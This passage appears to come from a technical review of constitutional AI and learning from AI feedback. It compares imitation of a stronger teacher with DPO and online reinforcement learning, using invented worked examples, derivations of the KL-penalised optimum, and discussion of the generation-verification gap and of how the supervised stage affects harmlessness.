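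Sharma and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to human feedback. People can often recognise an excellent answer that they lack the time or knowledge to write, so their comparisons may contain information that their written examples don't. GPT-4, by contrast, writes good answers readily and may even need more computation to compare two answers than to write one, since it has to read both.

The way the researchers built the preference pairs may explain part of the result. They paired an answer from the teacher with one from the fine-tuned student, because this worked better than pairing two of the student's answers. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, it was comparing its own answers with a weaker model's, and it presumably preferred its own most of the time. If so, DPO taught the student much the same thing as imitation had. The judge in constitutional AI compared two answers from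 SL-CAI, so its choices could teach finer distinctions.

Using GPT-4 as the evaluator may also have raised the scores of models trained to imitate it. If GPT-4 gives higher ratings to answers in its own style, a model trained on tens of thousands of its answers will score well partly because of style. Sharma and colleagues had no human ratings to check this against, and they didn't measure harmlessness.

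### Does the judge have to be stronger?

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats the criticism that many gains from AI feedback may be an artefact of a much stronger judge. Other results suggest that the judge's strength matters less than this implies. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), models trained on labels from OPT-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, were nearly as well aligned as those trained on labels from Llama-3-8B. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) highlights Lee and colleagues' finding that their assistant also became more helpful with a judge of its own size.

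Both results are consistent with the finding about teachers. If judges produce similar gains whether they are weak or as strong as GPT-4, the gain over GPT-3.5's examples may have been due more to the poor quality of those examples than to GPT-4's skill as a judge.

Bell and colleagues' results for Tulu-3-8B are harder to reconcile with Sharma and colleagues' account. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the supervised examples, yet reinforcement learning added a large improvement even though the judge was the untrained Tulu, a far weaker model. But the examples mainly taught a format for drafting and revising, and may have passed on little of GPT-4.1's ability.

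### Swapping data between Llama and Mistral

Sharma and colleagues tested two possible reasons why Llama 7B gained so little. Its own answers may not have let the judge produce useful feedback, or the model may not have been able to learn much from feedback. They trained Llama on preference data that included Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral on data that included Llama's.

| Model trained with DPO | Win rate with Llama 7B's answers | Win rate with Mistral 7B's answers |
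|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the data moved the win rate by 2.6 points, about one standard error of the difference, while changing the model moved it by 23.5 points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model may limit how much feedback can help, regardless of which answers the judge compares.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The table gives only final win rates, and part of the 23.5 points must be Mistral's lead before DPO. If the pairs were built as in the main experiment, the teacher also wrote half of the answers, so the swap changed only the other half. Still, when a small model fails to benefit from a preference stage, as in some of the open replications, the cause may be the model rather than the method.

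### Why the starting model matters so much

The drift-penalised objective explains why good supervised examples can be worth more than good feedback. Take a single prompt, and let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The solution is the formula behind DPO, here for a single prompt:

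$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To check this, replace the score in the objective with $\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$, as in the derivation of DPO. The $\pi_0$ terms cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big]$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which gives the same answers $\pi_0$ could already give, but with different probabilities.

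Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request in three ways, which the judge scores 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the formula multiplies their probabilities by 1, about 2.7 and about 7.4, then rescales them to sum to one. The starting probabilities below are invented, with one set for a model without a constitutional supervised stage and another for a model that has had one.

| Answer | Score | Without supervised stage: start | Optimum | With supervised stage: start | Optimum |
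|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful answer | 0 | 70% | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| Curt refusal | 1 | 25% | 39% | 20% | 9% |
| Explained refusal | 2 | 5% | 21% | 70% | 89% |

The judge and the penalty are the same in both cases, but without the supervised stage, the harmful answer is still the most common one. The share of curt refusals grows from 25% to 39% without the supervised stage and shrinks from 20% to 9% with it, because a curt refusal is better than what the first model usually writes and worse than what the second usually writes. Rewarding explanations more highly than curt refusals can therefore make a model more evasive if it rarely gave explanations to begin with.

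A student that perfectly imitated a teacher with the 10/20/70 mixture would produce that mixture regardless of how it behaved before. Reweighting can also raise explained refusals from 5% to 70%, but only if $\beta$ falls to about 0.38. Lowering the penalty makes the outcome more sensitive to small errors in the scores.

The example assumes that training finds the optimum, which real training doesn't. The preference model also has to learn the scores from pairs of answers. If 5% of the answers are explained refusals, only 9.5% of random pairs contain one explained refusal and one worse answer. If 70% are explained refusals, 42% of pairs do. These figures quantify Bai and colleagues' claim that the supervised stage reduces the need for exploration, because it gives the judge many more chances to reward explained refusals.

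How much reinforcement learning can add also depends on how varied the scores are. If $\lambda=1/\beta$ measures how strongly training follows the scores, the average score of the optimal policy rises at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\operatorname{Var}(r)$$

where both sides refer to the policy at that value of $\lambda$. If the judge gives all of a model's answers nearly the same score, there is almost nothing to gain. A student that has copied GPT-4 well may be in that position when GPT-4 judges it.

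### A simulation with 100 actions

Sharma and colleagues illustrated the same point with a bandit problem, a simple learning task in which a policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, each with a reward. They ranked 100 actions by true reward. The teacher's choices centred on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th.

The imitating policy learned from 500,000 of the teacher's choices. For the AI-feedback policy, the researchers drew 500,000 pairs of the student's choices, labelled the better one in each pair using the true reward, fitted a preference model and calculated the optimal policy with $\beta=0.1$. This policy improved on the student but earned a lower average reward than imitation, because the student hardly ever chose the best actions and the pairs therefore contained little evidence about them. A lower $\beta$ would in theory push the policy further up the ranking,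 but in practice the policy would exploit mistakes in the learned scores.

The result depends on the gap set between the teacher and the student in the simulation. Sharma and colleagues say that AI feedback could outperform imitation if the student's choices sometimes ranked above the 80th percentile. They also found that the AI-feedback policy's choices varied less in quality than the imitating policy's.

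### A better teacher need not be a bigger model

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a developer with the best model available has no stronger teacher to copy, which is one reason to study models that learn from their own judgments. Their framework covers both reinforcement learning and rejection sampling, a purely supervised alternative in which a model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and the model imitates only those that score above a threshold.

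Reinforcement learning and rejection sampling both multiply the model's original probabilities by a weight. Reinforcement learning uses $e^{r/\beta}$, while rejection sampling uses 1 for answers above the threshold and 0 for the rest. In the invented example, a developer who kept only explained refusals would need about 20 samples for each one kept if the model had no supervised stage, and fewer than 1.5 if it had one. The developer could then finish training with ordinary fine-tuning on the explained refusals.

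Critique and revision is another way to get a better teacher from the same model, so the supervised stage of constitutional training already uses a teacher that is better than the original model, at least at avoiding harm.

### What this predicts for constitutional AI

Nobody has run Sharma and colleagues' experiment on constitutional AI, so applying their argument to it takes some inference. In the 2022 method, the teacher and judge were of similar strength, and in the version with written reasoning they were the same model. Their argument therefore implies that the RL stage should have added little, but Bai and colleagues' raters found RL-CAI much more harmless than SL-CAI.

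Part of the explanation may be that SL-CAI was an imperfect copy of its teacher, which left more for reinforcement learning to improve. SL-CAI was less helpful than the helpful-only model, and on harmful requests it was trained on all four rounds of revision, not just the best. Sharma and colleagues instead trained their models on a single strong model's responses to every instruction.

Several other differences between the experiments could also explain the larger gain, and confounds in the 2022 comparison make their effects hard to separate.

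### Human labels and additional prompts

The RL stage in constitutional AI included human comparisons on helpfulness, while Sharma and colleagues used only AI labels. This difference fits their explanation of why human feedback can improve on imitation, and it is the most natural reason for RL-CAI's gain in helpfulness. It can't directly explain the gain in harmlessness, although the human labels may have helped there too by discouraging evasive replies.

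The RL stage also used about four times as many prompts as the supervised stage, but this is probably a minor factor. Llama 7B gained little when Sharma and colleagues gave it ten times as many supervised examples. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) nearly tripled the training set for a preference-trained summariser by adding prompts, and its win rate barely changed. Those additional prompts were ordinary instructions and posts to summarise, but red-team prompts use varied tricks, so a model might learn more from new ones.

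### Answers written during training

Sharma and colleagues used DPO on fixed preference pairs, whereas in RL-CAI the model kept generating new answers and learning from their scores. Their experiment may therefore underestimate what online reinforcement learning can do. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DPO as simpler and often strong, but notes that carefully tuned PPO can beat it on harder preference data, especially when a model needs to explore by generating its own answers.

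Swamy and colleagues tested this difference. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. The offline version used DPO on human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a preference model on the same comparisons, had the current summariser write 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They kept everything else the same, including the number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of data.

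This is odd, because the online version used no new human judgments. Its preference model learned from the same comparisons that DPO used, and passing data through a preference model can only lose information. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same best solution if the preference model and the summariser can represent exactly the same set of scoring rules. They conclude that generating new answers can't be the whole explanation, since the labels on those answers are only the preference model's predictions.

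The comparison is between two kinds of preference training, so it does not test plain imitation of a better teacher. But the gap of 10 to 12 points is about as large as the gain from AI feedback after training on GPT-3.5's examples. If online training had a similar advantage in Sharma and colleagues' setting, the second stage might have shown a clear benefit instead of "little or no benefit".

### When judging is easier than writing

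Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is that a model that judges answers well can be simpler than one that writes them well. Training then learns a fairly simple scoring rule from limited data and uses reinforcement learning to find answers that satisfy it, whereas DPO has to learn the more complicated skill of writing directly from the same data. *Position* (2026) notes that self-judged training in general relies on this difference.

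Swamy and colleagues supported this explanation with experiments in which writing a summary was about as easy as judging one. When they limited summaries to two words, online training added about one percentage point at most. They also tried scoring summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a reference summary. A judge would then need to know the reference text, and anyone who knew it could write it out. Online training added nothing there. They don't claim to have proved their explanation, only that it held up in more tests than the alternatives.

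Song and colleagues measured the difference across many models and tasks. For a generator $f$, a judge $g$ and an average quality $J$, they define the generation-verification gap as

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f\text{ reweighted by }g\text{'s scores}\big)-J(f)$$

Researchers sampled 128 answers to each question, kept those the judge rated highly, and measured how much more accurate these were than the full set. A stronger judge increased this gain when the generator stayed the same, but a stronger generator reduced it when the judge stayed the same, because the generator's mistakes were harder to spot. The reduction is what one would expect from Sharma and colleagues' result, because a better teacher makes the student a better generator and leaves the judge less to correct.

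The gap also depended heavily on the task. On trivia questions, it was below one percentage point for Qwen-2 models of every size, since checking an answer requires the same factual knowledge as producing it. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest of the four Qwen-2 models benefited from filtering its answers, which added 17 percentage points to its accuracy of about 9%. When models repeatedly trained on their own filtered answers to school maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, and their answers became less diverse.

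None of these tasks involved harm. Recognising a recipe for a bomb seems easier than writing a tactful refusal, but writing "I can't answer that" is easier than either. If Swamy and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning should add less when the goal is only to decline, and more when a request is subtle or the reply needs a good explanation. Judging may also be hard for models. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that language models are often better at producing answers than at choosing between them, and the harm labels from the 7-billion-parameter judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment led to worse-than-chance preferences.

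### A theory of learning values from one's own judgments

In *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, Robin Young (2026) of the University of Cambridge asks why self-judgment should work for values as well as for mathematics, since a model has no correct answers about values to check against. Young proposes that pretraining gives a model knowledge of human values that it doesn't fully use when it writes. A constitution in the prompt draws out this knowledge as judgments, and training on those judgments changes what the model writes.

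Young formalises the idea by treating each answer as a list of numbers, $h$, taken from inside the model. The true safety of an answer depends on how far $h$ points in a direction $v^*$, apart from some noise. The untrained model favours answers in a direction $w$, and the constitution leads the judge to favour a direction $v_c$. Substituting these into the formula for the best policy gives a new direction for writing:

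$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1}{\beta}\,v_c$$

In Young's example, $v^*=(1,\,0)$, $w=(0.1,\,0.995)$ and $v_c=(0.95,\,0.31)$. The untrained model is only slightly aligned with safety, at 0.1. With $\beta=1$, the new direction is $(1.05,\,1.305)$, or about $(0.63,\,0.78)$ after rescaling to length one, which raises the alignment to 0.63.

Young shows that a small amount of training raises average safety only if $v_c^{\top}\Sigma_w v^*>0$, where $\Sigma_w$ describes how the model's current answers vary. This means that the judge's score and true safety must tend to rise together across the answers the model gives. The reweighting formula leads to the same conclusion without assuming any directions, since true safety improves at a rate equal to its covariance with the score. Even an accurate judge therefore does little to improve safety if the answers hardly differ in safety.

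Young also argues that this kind of training has a ceiling, because a judge can't reward aspects of safety that the model doesn't represent. Larger models probably represent more of them, which would explain why they make better judges. A badly chosen constitution can make a model less safe, and Young suggests that even a harmless-looking principle such as "not being preachy" might do so. Three of Anthropic's 16 principles for the judge contained similar warnings, but RL-CAI still became more harmless than SL-CAI.

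The theory consists of derivations from strong assumptions, with no experiments of its own. It starts from an untrained model and leaves out the supervised stage. Requests to revise an answer mention harm just as the judge's principles do, so revision should draw on the same hidden knowledge, and a model trained to imitate the revised answers could then learn it. The theory gives a reason why a model can learn from its own judgments about values, but it doesn't explain why those judgments should still help after the model has been trained on revisions.

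### Harmlessness and rare failures

Consistency may matter more for harmlessness than for instruction-following. Sharma and colleagues note in a footnote that one terrible answer can spoil a strong model's average reward but counts as only one loss in a win rate. Eliminating rare terrible answers therefore does little to raise a model's AlpacaEval win rate, but it matters a great deal when a red-teamer gets several attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer at each turn, and the turns are independent, it has a 34% chance of giving at least one in four turns. At 2% per turn, the chance is 8%.

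In the invented example, the supervised stage cut harmful answers from 70% to 10%, and reinforcement learning then cut them to 2%. A preference model can give the remaining harmful answers low scores, whereas imitation has no direct way to mark them as bad. This is a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to matter more for harmlessness than for following ordinary instructions.

It doesn't fully account for the 2022 ratings, however, because those were also win rates. If raters were evenly split whenever both models gave harmless replies, SL-CAI would have had to give the only harmful reply in a third of all comparisons for RL-CAI to win two-thirds of them. That is a lot for a model trained on more than 700,000 revised answers, so raters probably also preferred the way RL-CAI worded its harmless replies.

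Among safety experiments, Mu and colleagues' work at OpenAI comes closest to testing Sharma and colleagues' claim, because the same large models supplied both the ideal answers and the grades. Reinforcement learning after imitation reduced the share of answers that the automatic grader marked unacceptable from 10.3% to 5.5%. An improvement of about five points would be modest on AlpacaEval, but here it nearly halved the number of unacceptable answers.
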